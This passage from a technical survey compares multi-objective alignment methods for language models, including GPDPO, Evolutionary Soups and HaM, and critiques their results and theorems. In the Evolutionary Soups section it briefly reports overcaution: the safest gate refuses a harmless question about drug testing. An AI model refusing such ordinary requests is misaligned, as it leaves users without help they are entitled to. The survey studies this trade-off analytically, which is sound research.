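Every response is above the mean on one objective and below it on the other, so the filter discards all four and the model learns nothing from this prompt. The filter thus loses the information that P is better than Q on both objectives. GDPO ranks P above Q, as any sum with positive weights would.

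The hard filter also takes away most of the developer's control over the trade-off. If all of a response's advantages have the same sign, their weighted sum has that sign for any positive weights. Apart from the effect of the final batch normalisation, changing the weights can alter the size of an update but not whether it encourages or discourages the response. A developer who finds the model too permissive would therefore gain little by raising the weight on harmlessness.

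Liu and colleagues tested GD²PO on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on tool calling. With Qwen2.5 7B, the hard filter scored higher than GDPO on both objectives for all three sets of prompts. Its overall average was 5.70, compared with 5.60 for GDPO and 5.43 for GRPO. With Llama 3.2 3B, the lead over GDPO was only 0.05. The same reward models scored the responses in training and testing, so some of the gain could come from exploiting their errors.

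The filter did worse when Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems while keeping its answers short. GD²PO averaged 39.5% on four benchmarks over two runs, while GDPO averaged 42.6% over three. The answers were about equally long. A likely reason is that the filter discards correct answers that are longer than their group's average, because their advantages are mixed. On hard problems, many correct answers may be long.

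### Recovering pairs from the discarded responses

GPDPO keeps the hard filter but looks for dominance among the responses it removes. *GPDPO* first examines what the filter does, using two Qwen3-1.7B models trained with GD²PO for tool calling. One was trained with rewards for correctness and length, and the other also had a reward for format.

Whether the filter keeps a response depends on the other responses in its group. If R and S had scored (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2), the same P would have been above both means and the filter would have kept it. The experiment measured this effect by keeping responses and their scores fixed while enlarging their groups from 4 to 64 responses. This changed 16.19% of the filter's decisions with two rewards and 27.09% with three.

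The filter also discarded good responses. Over 200 training steps with two rewards, it removed 35,937 responses, about 9% of those generated. Of the removed responses, 23% matched the correct tool call exactly, and 88% either dominated or were dominated by at least one of the other three responses to the same prompt. With three rewards, the figures were 27% and 87%.

To use these relations, GPDPO collects every dominance pair in the group:

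D = {(y⁺, y⁻) : y⁺ dominates y⁻}.

It then keeps only the pairs in which the filter discarded at least one response. Call this set E. In the example, D and E both contain a single pair, P over Q, because R and S don't dominate each other and neither is comparable with P or Q.

GPDPO trains on each pair in E with a loss much like the one in DPO:

L_pair = −log σ(β[u(y⁺) − u(y⁻)]),

where u(y) is the average over the response's tokens of log[π(token)/π_old(token)]. Here π is the model being trained and π_old is the model that generated the group. Unlike DPO, GPDPO averages these terms instead of adding them up, and it replaces π_old at every step. The full loss is GD²PO's loss plus λ times the average of L_pair over all the pairs in the batch, with β and λ both set to 0.1.

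A stop-gradient rule limits which responses the pairwise loss can change. If the filter kept one member of a pair, the algorithm treats that response's u as a constant, so the loss adjusts only the discarded member. GD²PO already updates the kept response. If the filter discarded both members, the loss adjusts both.

Suppose we add a fifth response, T, with scores (0.9, 0.9). T is above both new means, so the filter keeps it and still discards the other four. T dominates all four, and P dominates Q, so there are five pairs. The pairwise loss leaves T alone and lowers R and S once each. It lowers Q twice, because Q loses to both T and P. P loses to T but beats Q, so the two pushes on P roughly cancel. They cancel exactly at the start of a step, when π and π_old are identical and every pair has equal force.

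The main attraction of GPDPO is that dominance between two responses doesn't depend on the rest of the group. But the method fixes only part of the diagnosed problem. The original filter still determines which responses get an ordinary update and which pairs enter E, so both still vary with the group.

### Results on API-Bank

Two Qwen3 models were trained on 3,920 tool-calling examples, with four responses per prompt. They were then tested on API-Bank, which has 597 questions at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the percentage that each model answered correctly.

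| Method | 1.7B, two rewards | 1.7B, three rewards | 4B, two rewards | 4B, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.47 | 59.80 | 64.82 | 64.15 |
| GDPO | 60.97 | 61.14 | 65.49 | 62.31 |
| GD²PO | 62.48 | 62.48 | 64.66 | 63.32 |
| GPDPO | 64.99 | 63.32 | 66.00 | 65.33 |

GPDPO came first in all four columns, but its leads over the next-best method were small, at 15, 5, 3 and 7 questions respectively. With 597 questions, sampling alone gives each percentage a standard error of about 2 points.

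Training adds more variation, and each figure in the table comes from one selected run. Liu and colleagues repeated their own API-Bank experiments five times, with other models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 1 to 8 points, depending on the model and method. A lead of 2.5 points in one run could easily disappear in another. GPDPO led every time, which is some evidence in its favor, but repeated runs would be much more convincing.

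### Dominance or just more pairs?

Adding a pairwise loss gives the model more training signal, which might help regardless of how the pairs are chosen. To test this, one variant of GPDPO ordered the responses by their combined reward instead of by dominance. The table compares this variant with others, all using Qwen3-1.7B and two rewards.

| Variant | Correct (%) | Questions correct out of 597 |
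|---|---|---|
| Full GPDPO | 64.99 | 388 |
| Pairs change the advantages, with no pairwise loss | 63.82 | 381 |
| Pairs only where one response is better on every reward | 63.48 | 379 |
| Initial model as a fixed reference | 62.81 | 375 |
| GD²PO, with no pairs | 62.48 | 373 |
| Pairs ordered by combined reward | 61.81 | 369 |

Ordering by combined reward was worse than using no pairs. This is the paper's most informative result because it suggests that the benefit comes from choosing pairs by dominance and that extra pairs alone don't help.

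In the example, the combined rewards are 1.3 for P, 1.1 for Q and 1.0 for both R and S. Ranking by these sums keeps P over Q and adds four more pairs, in which P and Q each beat R and S. All four favour the more helpful response over the more harmless one. This brings back the conflicts that the filter was meant to remove, and the model is trained on each one as if it were a clear preference.

Like the main results, the ablation is weak because it has only one run per variant. Of the 19 questions that separate dominance from combined reward, 8 come from the middle difficulty level, which has only 67 questions.

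Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on this point in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. They ran a similar comparison three times per method. Their method, POLPO, treats each test of a program as a separate objective and compares programs by dominance. It then raises the total probability of all complete rankings that agree with these dominance relations. If y₁ dominates y₃ and neither is comparable with y₂, three rankings agree, with y₂ in first, second or third place.

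On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, Qwen3-0.6B solved 44.7% of problems with POLPO and 42.0% when the same method ranked programs by the number of tests passed. With Qwen3-4B, the scores were 67.9% and 67.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Ranking by dominance therefore beat ranking by the sum here too, but clearly only for the smaller model.

A toy experiment shows how training on a summed reward can neglect one test. A small policy had to complete a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, with one test for each number from 1 to 60. After 153,600 sampled programs, GRPO with the share of tests passed as its reward had an average pass rate of 98.07%, but only a 0.03% chance of passing the test for 33, the one number in the range that needs "FizzBuzz". Failing that test barely lowers the reward,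 because it is only one of 60. POLPO had a 99.28% chance of passing it.

Dominance pairs don't help on every task, however. Yamashita and colleagues also trained models with the ordinary DPO loss on all the dominance pairs in each group, without GRPO or a filter. On MBPP, the smaller model trained this way solved 39.7% of problems, compared with 42.5% for GRPO rewarded by the share of tests passed. On IFM5, whose prompts contain up to five checkable instructions, DPO on dominance pairs satisfied every instruction 61.0% of the time, compared with 57.1% for GRPO and 56.8% for GDPO. Combining the pairs with a conventional update, as GPDPO does, may therefore matter as much as the pairs themselves, but no published test separates the two on the same task.

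### What the pairs teach

Most of GPDPO's pairs are tied on one reward. In the two-reward run, 56% of pairs had equally correct responses with different length rewards, and another 32% had the same length reward but differed in correctness. The length reward increases with longer thinking, up to 512 words, so over half of the recovered signal trains the model to think longer.

Longer thinking may improve accuracy, which would explain some of GPDPO's lead without any better handling of conflicts. There is little support for this in the final length rewards, which are nearly equal at 0.981 for GPDPO and 0.979 for GD²PO, but these rewards don't capture differences beyond 512 words. Dropping the tied pairs led to nine fewer correct answers, so the ties may be useful. Running GPDPO with only the pairs that differ in correctness would show whether the length ties contribute anything.

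Correctness, format and thinking length also differ from helpfulness and harmlessness because a model can satisfy all three at once. Every method in the API-Bank comparison ended with a length reward above 0.95, and with three rewards the format was right at least 98.9% of the time. The conflicts arose during training and had largely disappeared by the end. Liu and colleagues found that conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness persisted throughout training. GPDPO has no published results on those two objectives.

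GPDPO probably has less to learn from when few responses dominate one another. In the firework example, the filter discards A (0.9, 0.2) and C (0.2, 0.9) because neither dominates, or is dominated by, any other response. B (0.5, 0.5) sits on both means, so its advantage is zero. Before the batch step, GPDPO therefore learns only to avoid D (0.4, 0.4). Yamashita and colleagues report the same limitation for POLPO, where a group gives no signal if none of its responses dominates another, even if every response could be better. Methods that set advantages directly by dominance rank also have to break ties between such responses.

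Adding objectives should make the shortage of pairs worse. This effect is barely visible in GPDPO's diagnosis, probably because the third reward, format, is pass or fail and so is often tied. A third objective with finely graded scores would leave more of the discarded responses without a pair.

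## Evolving a population of model mixtures: Evolutionary Soups

GPDPO produces one model and therefore one trade-off. An evolutionary algorithm instead keeps a population of candidates and is designed to spread them along the whole front, so one search can give a developer dozens of models to choose from.

The search runs in rounds called generations. In each generation, the algorithm creates new candidates by combining existing ones (crossover) and making small random changes (mutation). It then scores the candidates and selects which survive. It needs only the scores, not their gradients, so an objective can be anything a developer can measure. Emmerich and Deutz note that crossover and mutation have to suit the problem, and that the algorithms differ mainly in how they select survivors.

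### Which candidates survive

Suppose four candidate models have the same scores as the four firework responses, and only three can survive. NSGA-II and SMS-EMOA both discard D (0.4, 0.4) because B dominates it.

The two rules can disagree when only part of a layer fits. SMS-EMOA then removes the candidate that contributes the least hypervolume, while NSGA-II compares crowding distances. A candidate's crowding distance is the gap between its nearest neighbours on either side, averaged over the objectives. A candidate at the end of the layer has a neighbour on only one side, so NSGA-II treats its distance as infinite.

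Suppose crossover of A and B produces a new model, G, that scores (0.8, 0.3). None of A, B, C and G dominates another, and the algorithm must discard one of them.

| Candidate | Scores | Crowding distance | Hypervolume contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.2) | infinite | 0.02 |
| G | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| C | (0.2, 0.9) | infinite | 0.08 |

NSGA-II removes G, which has the least space around it. With (0, 0) as the reference point, SMS-EMOA removes A, the most helpful model, because G already covers most of the area that A dominates. With (−0.2, −0.2), A would contribute 0.04 to the total dominated area, and SMS-EMOA would remove G instead. A developer who wants to keep the extremes therefore has to choose the reference point carefully.

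### A gate that mixes frozen experts

Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, start like rewarded soups, with one expert trained for each objective. Each expert is the same base model plus its own LoRA correction. Rewarded soups mixes the experts in fixed proportions. Evolutionary Soups adds a small network, the gate, which chooses new proportions for every token at every layer. The output of a layer's feed-forward block becomes

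o = FFN(h) + λ₁(h)·Δ₁(h) + … + λ_N(h)·Δ_N(h).

Here h is the token's vector at that layer, FFN is the frozen block of the base model, and Δᵢ is the correction from expert i. The gate produces the proportions λᵢ, which are never negative and sum to 1. All layers share one gate, but its output changes from layer to layer because h does.

The gate can therefore rely on the harmlessness expert for a dangerous question and on the helpfulness expert for an innocent one. To estimate the possible gain, Kong and colleagues tried many mixtures on each prompt and kept the best. Compared with using the preference vector itself as the mixture, this raised the weighted score by up to 13.1% on BeaverTails and up to 24.7% on summarisation. Some of that gain might come from using a better fixed mixture for every prompt, which the experiment did not test separately.

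The experts stay frozen while the gates evolve. Each generation has four steps:

1. Draw 1,024 new prompts.
2. Create new gates by taking each parameter at random from one of two parents, then adding random noise to some of the parameters.
3. Let every old and new gate answer the prompts, and score the answers with one reward model per objective.
4. Discard the dominated gates. From the rest, pick the gate that adds most hypervolume to those already picked, and repeat until the population is full.

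Using new prompts each time makes a gate less likely to survive because of one lucky batch. Step 4 resembles SMS-EMOA, but it builds a set from scratch instead of removing one member.

The search does not use user preferences, so this is an a-posteriori method. When a user provides a preference vector, the system looks up the gate with the best weighted sum or Tchebycheff score.

### What the theorems prove

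Kong and colleagues prove that this lookup returns the best evolved gate for any preference. This is true almost by definition, and it does not show how close the evolved gates are to the true Pareto front.

They also prove that gates of this kind can reach trade-offs that no fixed mixture of the experts can. The proof assumes that h contains enough information to determine the best proportions, that these proportions change continuously with h, and that the gate is wide enough to approximate them. Under these assumptions such gates exist, but random mutation may not find them.

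Another theorem bounds how long a poor gate can survive by luck. If a gate scores below every non-dominated gate on some objective by a margin δ, its chance of surviving T generations is at most ρᵀ, where ρ = 2·exp(−2nδ²) for scores between 0 and 1 and n prompts per generation. With 1,024 prompts and a margin of 0.05, ρ is about 0.012. The bound leaves out many dominated candidates. For example, it doesn't apply to model D, which is more helpful than C and more harmless than A.

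Selection can lower the population's hypervolume on the current prompts, although the same theorem states that it never does. Suppose the population has two places, held by gates that score (1, 0.45) and (0.45, 1), and a new gate scores (0.7, 0.7). With the reference point at (0, 0), the old pair has a hypervolume of 0.6975. Step 4 picks the new gate first, because its hypervolume of 0.49 is more than the 0.45 of either old gate alone. It then adds one of the old gates, and the new pair has a hypervolume of 0.625.

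The mistake is in a lemma that picking gates one at a time finds the best possible set for up to three objectives. *Fast Greedy Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (2021) gives a weaker guarantee, that the result has at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible hypervolume. Finding the best set is NP-hard for three or more objectives. For two, *Lazy Greedy Hypervolume Subset Selection from Large Candidate Solution Sets* (2020) cites fast exact algorithms, and using one would have made the claim true for BeaverTails. The error doesn't affect the experiments, but it removes the guarantee of steady progress.

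### Better balanced models, at a price

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B. The objectives were helpfulness and safety on BeaverTails; harmlessness, helpfulness and humour in HH-RLHF conversations; and quality, faithfulness and semantic similarity in summaries. The population was 20 gates for two objectives and 40 for three. The search ran for 30 generations on BeaverTails, 80 on summaries and 105 on conversations. If each generation created as many gates as it kept, the search required about 1.2 million responses for BeaverTails and 8.6 million for conversations.

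The table gives the weighted score, averaged over 11 preference vectors for BeaverTails and 21 for the other tasks. HoE is another 2026 method that routes between experts, but it trains its routers with PPO. The GPU hours cover all three tasks and include training the experts.

| Method | BeaverTails | Summaries | Conversations | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per weight vector | 0.709 | 0.659 | 0.746 | 944 |
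| Rewarded soups | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.701 | 152 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.700 | 152 |
| HoE | 0.743 | 0.640 | 0.690 | 292 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.491 | 0.585 | 0.671 | 45 |
| Evolutionary Soups | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.732 | 502 |

Evolutionary Soups also had a higher hypervolume than rewarded soups and the other methods that can change the trade-off without retraining. Kong and colleagues show most of these hypervolumes only in a bar chart, but they report that HoE reached 0.603 on BeaverTails, compared with 0.807 for Evolutionary Soups.

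The Evolutionary Soups paper treats the separately trained models as an upper bound. That bound doesn't hold on BeaverTails, where those models did worse than rewarded soups, probably because something went wrong in training. With 10% of the weight on helpfulness, the separately trained model scored 0.486 and the rewarded soup 0.870.

The comparison with rewarded soups is also somewhat unfair. Evolutionary Soups picks its best gate for each preference, but rewarded soups always gives a user who puts 30% of the weight on helpfulness the 30–70 soup. That soup scored 0.651, while the pure safety expert would have scored at least 0.67 for the same user, so rewarded soups would also have gained from picking the best of its models.

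Picking doesn't explain all of the gain. At equal weights, where the difference on BeaverTails was largest, the evolved gate scored 0.613 and the soup 0.517. Judging by the reported scores, a weighted sum could have found this gate, although Kong and colleagues credit the evolutionary search with reaching non-convex parts of the front, where weighted sums fail. The scores at eight of the eleven preferences fit just two gates, one at each end of the front, with scores of roughly (0.98, 0.03) and (0.06, 0.96) for helpfulness and safety. Choosing between these two by coin toss would average 0.51 at equal weights. The gate used at equal weights beats that, so it lies where the front bulges outwards, which weighted sums can reach.

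The sample responses illustrate the trade-off. When asked how to hack a computer network, one gate started to explain how an attack works, another refused but suggested learning about network security, and a third cited its content policy. As cautious models often do, the safest gate also refused a harmless question, "Do you know much about drug testing?", and a judge model gave its response 0.10 for helpfulness.

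Kong and colleagues chose the gates in these examples separately for each prompt, so a user with fixed preferences would not see the same neat progression. They present the same gate as the most helpful on a prompt about drug testing and as the safest on one about burglary.

The ablations on BeaverTails replace one part of the method at a time. The table gives their hypervolumes.

| Variant | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 7B |
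|---|---|---|
| Full Evolutionary Soups | 0.807 | 0.888 |
| NSGA-II selection | 0.786 | 0.879 |
| Same proportions at every layer | 0.654 | 0.871 |
| Gate trained by gradient descent | 0.603 | 0.846 |

Letting the proportions vary between layers made a large difference for Llama but almost none for Qwen. Selecting by hypervolume slightly outperformed NSGA-II, as expected, since hypervolume was also the evaluation metric.

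The last row is a poor test of evolution against gradients because it reports results for HoE, which differs from Evolutionary Soups in more than its training algorithm. In a more direct test, Kong and colleagues trained the evolved gates further with PPO, which improved some and made others worse. They interpret this as a sign that the search had nearly converged, but the improvement in some gates shows that further gains were possible.

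### Evolving the adapters themselves

*EvoPref* evolves the corrections themselves. Each of its 32 candidates is a LoRA adapter for Mistral 7B, and the objectives are helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Mutation adds noise to an adapter, and crossover averages the two small matrices in each correction with the matching ones from another adapter. Selection follows NSGA-II. A separate archive divides the space of scores into 1,000 cells and keeps at most one adapter in each, so the search doesn't lose unusual trade-offs it has found.

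Over 30 runs of 48 GPU hours, NSGA-II with an archive reached a median hypervolume of 0.84, compared with 0.82 for SMS-EMOA and 0.80 for MOEA/D. The archive accounts for NSGA-II's lead, which contrasts with the result from Kong and colleagues. Without the archive, the hypervolume fell to 0.79, below that of SMS-EMOA. Without crowding distance, it was 0.81.

A random baseline reached a hypervolume of 0.75, so much of the hypervolume probably comes from the starting model, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The gain in quality over ordinary training was also small. On RewardBench, a test of how well models predict human preferences, *EvoPref* scored 75.5% and the best gradient method 75.0%. The evolutionary search mainly added choice, producing an average of 187 adapters per run, while each gradient method produced one model.

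Other teams use NSGA-II to merge complete models, usually to combine skills. *Mergenetic* (2025) describes a search for mixtures of 7-billion-parameter models that answer questions in Italian, Dutch, German and English, with one objective per language. The search used 25 candidates, seven iterations and only 20 questions per language. With so few questions, one more correct answer raises a score by five percentage points, so chance can easily determine which candidate dominates.

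### Why the search covers so few parameters

A gate has about 1.05 million parameters, while Llama 2 7B has nearly seven billion. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* that random changes can improve a model even with billions of parameters, contrary to the usual view that they rarely help at that scale. They adjusted every parameter in models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 random variations per step. On an arithmetic puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B reached 61.2% accuracy, against 51.3% for the best reinforcement learning run.

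But their method optimises a single reward and produces a single model. It adds up the random changes, weighted by how well each one scored, and moves the model in the resulting direction. Each of the 30 variations exists only while it is being tested, and the algorithm stores its random seed instead of a copy of the model. Covering a Pareto front requires keeping the whole population. Twenty full copies of Llama 2 7B would take up 280 GB, compared with about 40 MB for twenty gates.

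Evaluation is the other constraint. Scoring each candidate requires generating hundreds of responses, which Kong and colleagues name as their main bottleneck. *MERGE³* (2025) reduces this work by testing candidates on a small set of questions and estimating their full scores statistically.

Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, go further and search over only one to eight merging parameters. After each test, their method updates its statistical predictions of untested mixtures' scores, then tests the mixture with the largest expected gain in hypervolume. With about 100 tests per run, it beat random search in 11 of 12 comparisons on following instructions, mathematics and coding. Its advantage was small with a single parameter, where random search already covers the range well. The Bayesian runs also had 4 to 18 more tests than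 the random ones, which slightly inflates their results.

A small search space limits the front the search can reach. The gate can only blend what the experts have learned, and because its proportions sum to 1, it cannot strengthen or subtract an expert's correction. If one expert has learned to give full instructions and the other to refuse, the gate can learn which requests should get which treatment. But evolution can produce a careful partial answer like B only if some blend of the two experts produces it.

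Kong and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which may explain why Evolutionary Soups trailed the separately trained models on conversations. They attribute the gap to making the trade-off adjustable without retraining. But MAESTRO offers the same control and matched separately trained models in its own experiments, so the frozen experts are a likelier cause. Kong and colleagues suggest training the experts and gates together, which would widen the reachable front but lose much of the saving that makes the search practical.

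## Training a set of models to maximise hypervolume: HaM

Evolutionary Soups uses hypervolume to decide which gates survive, but training can also maximise hypervolume directly. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, December 2024) introduced HaM, which trains several policies together so that they spread out along the Pareto front. People choose among them afterwards.

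Mukherjee and colleagues describe HaM as the first a-posteriori method for aligning language models. They count a method as a priori if it needs a preference vector at any point, even if the user supplies it after training, as with rewarded soups. Under the definition Emmerich and Deutz use, picking from several models trained with different weights already counts as a posteriori. HaM is new in that nobody supplies weights at any stage.

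Deist, Grewal and colleagues (2021) had already trained sets of neural networks this way, though not language models, in *Multi-Objective Learning to Predict Pareto Fronts Using Hypervolume Maximization*. In one of their experiments, five networks outlined the prostate in medical scans. Experts can disagree about the boundary, so a clinician would pick from the five outlines.

### From likelihoods to an area

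HaM starts from a fixed dataset of prompts and responses, with every reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy with parameters θ gets this score on objective j:

Lⱼ(θ) = the average of rⱼ(x, y) · log p(y|x; θ) over the dataset.

This is the quantity that ordinary supervised fine-tuning maximises, except that each response counts in proportion to its reward. Log-probabilities are never positive and have no lower limit, so HaM rescales the score:

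L̄ⱼ(θ) = max{(Lⱼ(θ) + z)/z, 0}.

The developer chooses z. A policy with Lⱼ at or below −z scores 0, and the highest possible score is 1.

With two objectives, the hypervolume of two policies is the sum of their rectangles minus the overlap:

L̄₁(θ₁)·L̄₂(θ₁) + L̄₁(θ₂)·L̄₂(θ₂) − min(L̄₁(θ₁), L̄₁(θ₂)) · min(L̄₂(θ₁), L̄₂(θ₂)).

Suppose two policies have the scores of A (0.9, 0.2) and C (0.2, 0.9) from the firework example. Each policy's rectangle has an area of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the two rectangles overlap in an area of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the hypervolume is 0.18 + 0.18 − 0.04 = 0.32.

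For K policies and J objectives, the formula becomes

HV = Σ (−1)^(|S|−1) · ∏ⱼ min L̄ⱼ(θₖ),

where the sum runs over every non-empty group S of policies, and each minimum is over the policies k in that group. This is the inclusion–exclusion rule: add the single boxes, subtract the overlaps of pairs, add back the overlaps of triples, and so on. With B (0.5, 0.5) as a third policy, it gives 0.61 − 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.41. HaM raises this number by gradient ascent on all the policies at once.

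The gradient is effectively a weighted sum whose weights keep changing. With only A and C in the set, raising A's helpfulness slightly adds a strip 0.2 tall, which is A's harmlessness. Raising A's harmlessness slightly adds a strip 0.7 wide, which is how far A's rectangle extends beyond C's. Training therefore puts 3.5 times as much weight on harmlessness as on helpfulness for A, and moves it towards the middle.

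The choice of z can reverse this, because z sets the reference point. If we measure from (−10, −10) instead of the origin, the first strip is 10.2 tall and the second is still 0.7 wide, so training pushes A almost entirely towards helpfulness. The developer doesn't have to choose weights with HaM, but z still influences where the policies end up. z may also have to be large, because a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has a log-probability of −230.

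A policy gets no gradient of its own when another policy beats it on every objective, because improving it slightly does not change the total hypervolume. Deist and colleagues avoid this by sorting solutions into non-dominated layers and maximising each layer's hypervolume separately. HaM uses the plain hypervolume formula, so a dominated policy improves only through parameters it shares with the others.

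### Keeping the cost down

For K policies, the sum has 2ᴷ − 1 terms, which is 31 for five policies and over a million for twenty. Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy (2020), in *Differentiable Expected Hypervolume Improvement for Parallel Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, say that people rarely compute hypervolume this way because of the number of terms. For five policies, the extra work is trivial next to running a language model. With two or three objectives it is also avoidable, since Deist and colleagues cite an algorithm that finds the gradient in time proportional to K log K.

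Mukherjee and colleagues propose a different shortcut for larger sets, based on a result by Zhang and Golovin (2020), in *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization*. Draw a ray from the reference point in a random direction w, and measure how far it travels before it leaves the region that the set dominates. The hypervolume is proportional to the average of

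max over k of min over j of (L̄ⱼ(θₖ)/wⱼ)ᴶ.

The minimum gives the point where the ray leaves one policy's box, and the maximum selects the policy whose box contains the ray for longest. Computation then grows in proportion to K, but the result is an estimate whose error shrinks with the square root of the number of rays. HaM's experiments did not use this shortcut because they trained only a few policies.

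Computing Lⱼ over the whole dataset at every step would also be slow, so HaM estimates it from a batch of B examples. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in the hypervolume is at most

JK · √(log(JK/δ) / (2B)),

provided that z is at least as large as the most negative log-probability in the data. But their experiments used batches of eight. With two objectives, five policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 5.8, and the hypervolume can never exceed 1. Getting the bound down to 0.1 would take about 26,500 examples per batch. The real error is probably much smaller than the bound, but the theorem gives no assurance at the batch size they used.

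Finally, HaM saves resources by sharing one transformer among all K policies. Each policy has its own output head, the final matrix that turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The main saving is in computation, because one pass through the shared transformer serves every head. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an internal state of 4,096 numbers, one head has about 205 million parameters, so four extra heads make a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 12% larger. Separate LoRA corrections could well take up less space than the extra heads.

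### Likelihood is a poor stand-in for reward

HaM maximises the hypervolume of scores for existing text. Its objective includes no reward for the text the policies generate, and the difference is large even in the firework example.

Suppose the dataset contains responses A, B, C and D equally often, and a policy can give them any probabilities. The policy with the highest helpfulness-weighted likelihood gives each response a probability proportional to its helpfulness. The table compares this policy with others.

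| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the dataset | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best helpfulness-weighted likelihood | 45% | 25% | 10% | 20% | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Best harmlessness-weighted likelihood | 10% | 25% | 45% | 20% | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Best for equal weights | 27.5% | 25% | 27.5% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0.55 | 0.55 |

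A policy that always gives A would average 0.9 for helpfulness, but HaM would score it 0 because it gives the other responses in the dataset zero probability. Every policy on HaM's own front lies between the second and third rows of the table and gives D a fifth of the time, although B is better on both objectives.

Fixed weights would produce exactly these policies too. The weighted likelihoods are concave in the probabilities, so for unrestricted policies each Pareto-optimal choice maximises some weighted sum of them. HaM's contribution is to space the policies out automatically.

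The zero point of the rewards also matters, unlike in RLHF. If we add 1 to each helpfulness score and halve the result to stay within the range, the most helpful policy's average falls from 0.63 to 0.54 on the original scale.

*Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2025), a later paper by Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, analyses this kind of objective for a single reward. Mukherjee and Lai were also HaM's first and last authors. The paper proves that the weighted log-likelihood, plus a constant, is never higher than the policy's expected reward. The two are equal when the policy matches the one that produced the data, but Mukherjee and colleagues expect a wide gap in practice. Weighted likelihood therefore guides training well at first, but less well as the policy moves further from the one that produced the data. They still report clear gains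 over supervised fine-tuning and DPO in teaching models to ask clarifying questions, so the approximation can be useful.

### The main baseline: Rewards-in-Context

HaM's main competitor in the experiments was Rewards-in-Context, or RiC, which trains one model to produce responses with requested scores. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, describe three stages:

1. Score every response in the dataset on each objective, write the scores into the prompt, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the response.
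2. Ask the model for responses with the maximum score on all objectives except one, and a random score on that one. Score the results, discard those below a threshold on every objective, and fine-tune again on the rest, along with original examples that pass the same filter.
3. Convert the user's preference vector into scores to request. With N objectives, a weight of at least 1/N becomes a request for the highest score in the data, and smaller weights become proportionally lower requests.

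Weights of 70% on helpfulness and 30% on harmlessness therefore become a request for maximum helpfulness and for harmlessness 60% of the way up its range. Equal weights become a request for the maximum on both, which in the firework example would be (0.9, 0.9). None of the responses achieves those scores, so the model has to extrapolate.

With Llama 2 7B, RiC produced better Pareto fronts than rewarded soups and weighted-sum reinforcement learning. It took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for five reinforcement learning runs. Mukherjee and colleagues cite this result as their reason for leaving the older methods out of their comparison. Later tests weaken that reasoning, because RiC performed better than rewarded soups in a comparison by Gu and colleagues but worse in one by Lee and colleagues.

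### HaM's results

Mukherjee and colleagues ran each task in three settings: OPT-350m, OPT-6.7B, and OPT-350m with two extra rounds of training that added model-generated responses. HaM had five heads. The second baseline used separate models, each trained on a fixed weighted sum of the likelihood scores. For two objectives, it used five models, and RiC received the same five preference vectors.

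Here, one method dominates another if every point on the second method's front is dominated by some point on the first's. The table counts the settings in which HaM did this.

| Task | HaM dominates RiC | HaM dominates the weighted-sum models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Harmlessness and humour | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Summaries: faithfulness and avoiding hallucination | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
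| Harmlessness, helpfulness and humour | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The results are mixed for harmlessness and helpfulness. In one setting, HaM dominated both RiC and the weighted-sum models, and RiC also dominated the weighted-sum models. In another, HaM dominated only the weighted-sum models, and in the third no method dominated any other. Mukherjee and colleagues call HaM the best method on this task "judging by the number of domination wins" and report that it reached the highest helpfulness.

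HaM did best on harmlessness and humour, where it dominated both baselines every time. With all three objectives, HaM dominated the baselines in two settings, even though they had ten preference vectors. Its average rewards there were generally higher than RiC's, but only slightly higher than or comparable to the weighted-sum models'.

These wins are hard to interpret because of how the fronts were drawn. Mukherjee and colleagues grouped 200 test prompts into clusters and plotted one point for each policy on each cluster. A single head can therefore produce a whole front, and several in the paper do. Some of the spread comes from differences between prompts, which a user cannot choose. An easy cluster may also supply the points that dominate all the others. Yang and colleagues instead averaged each model's scores over 2,000 prompts, which gives one point per preference vector.

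It is also unclear why HaM beat the weighted-sum models. In theory the two methods have the same front, so the gain may come from sharing a transformer across five policies or from the way the heads are trained. Training five heads on one transformer with five fixed weightings would isolate the effect of the hypervolume objective. The paper also found that eight heads had a clearly better front than four, but this doesn't help much to explain the gain, because a larger set has more points and so more chances to do well.

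### Should every head be on offer?

Users who choose by comparing a few finished models don't have to interpret weights or turn their preferences into numbers. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Preferences, Few Policies* that even a user who is sure of the right weights may not like the model they produce.

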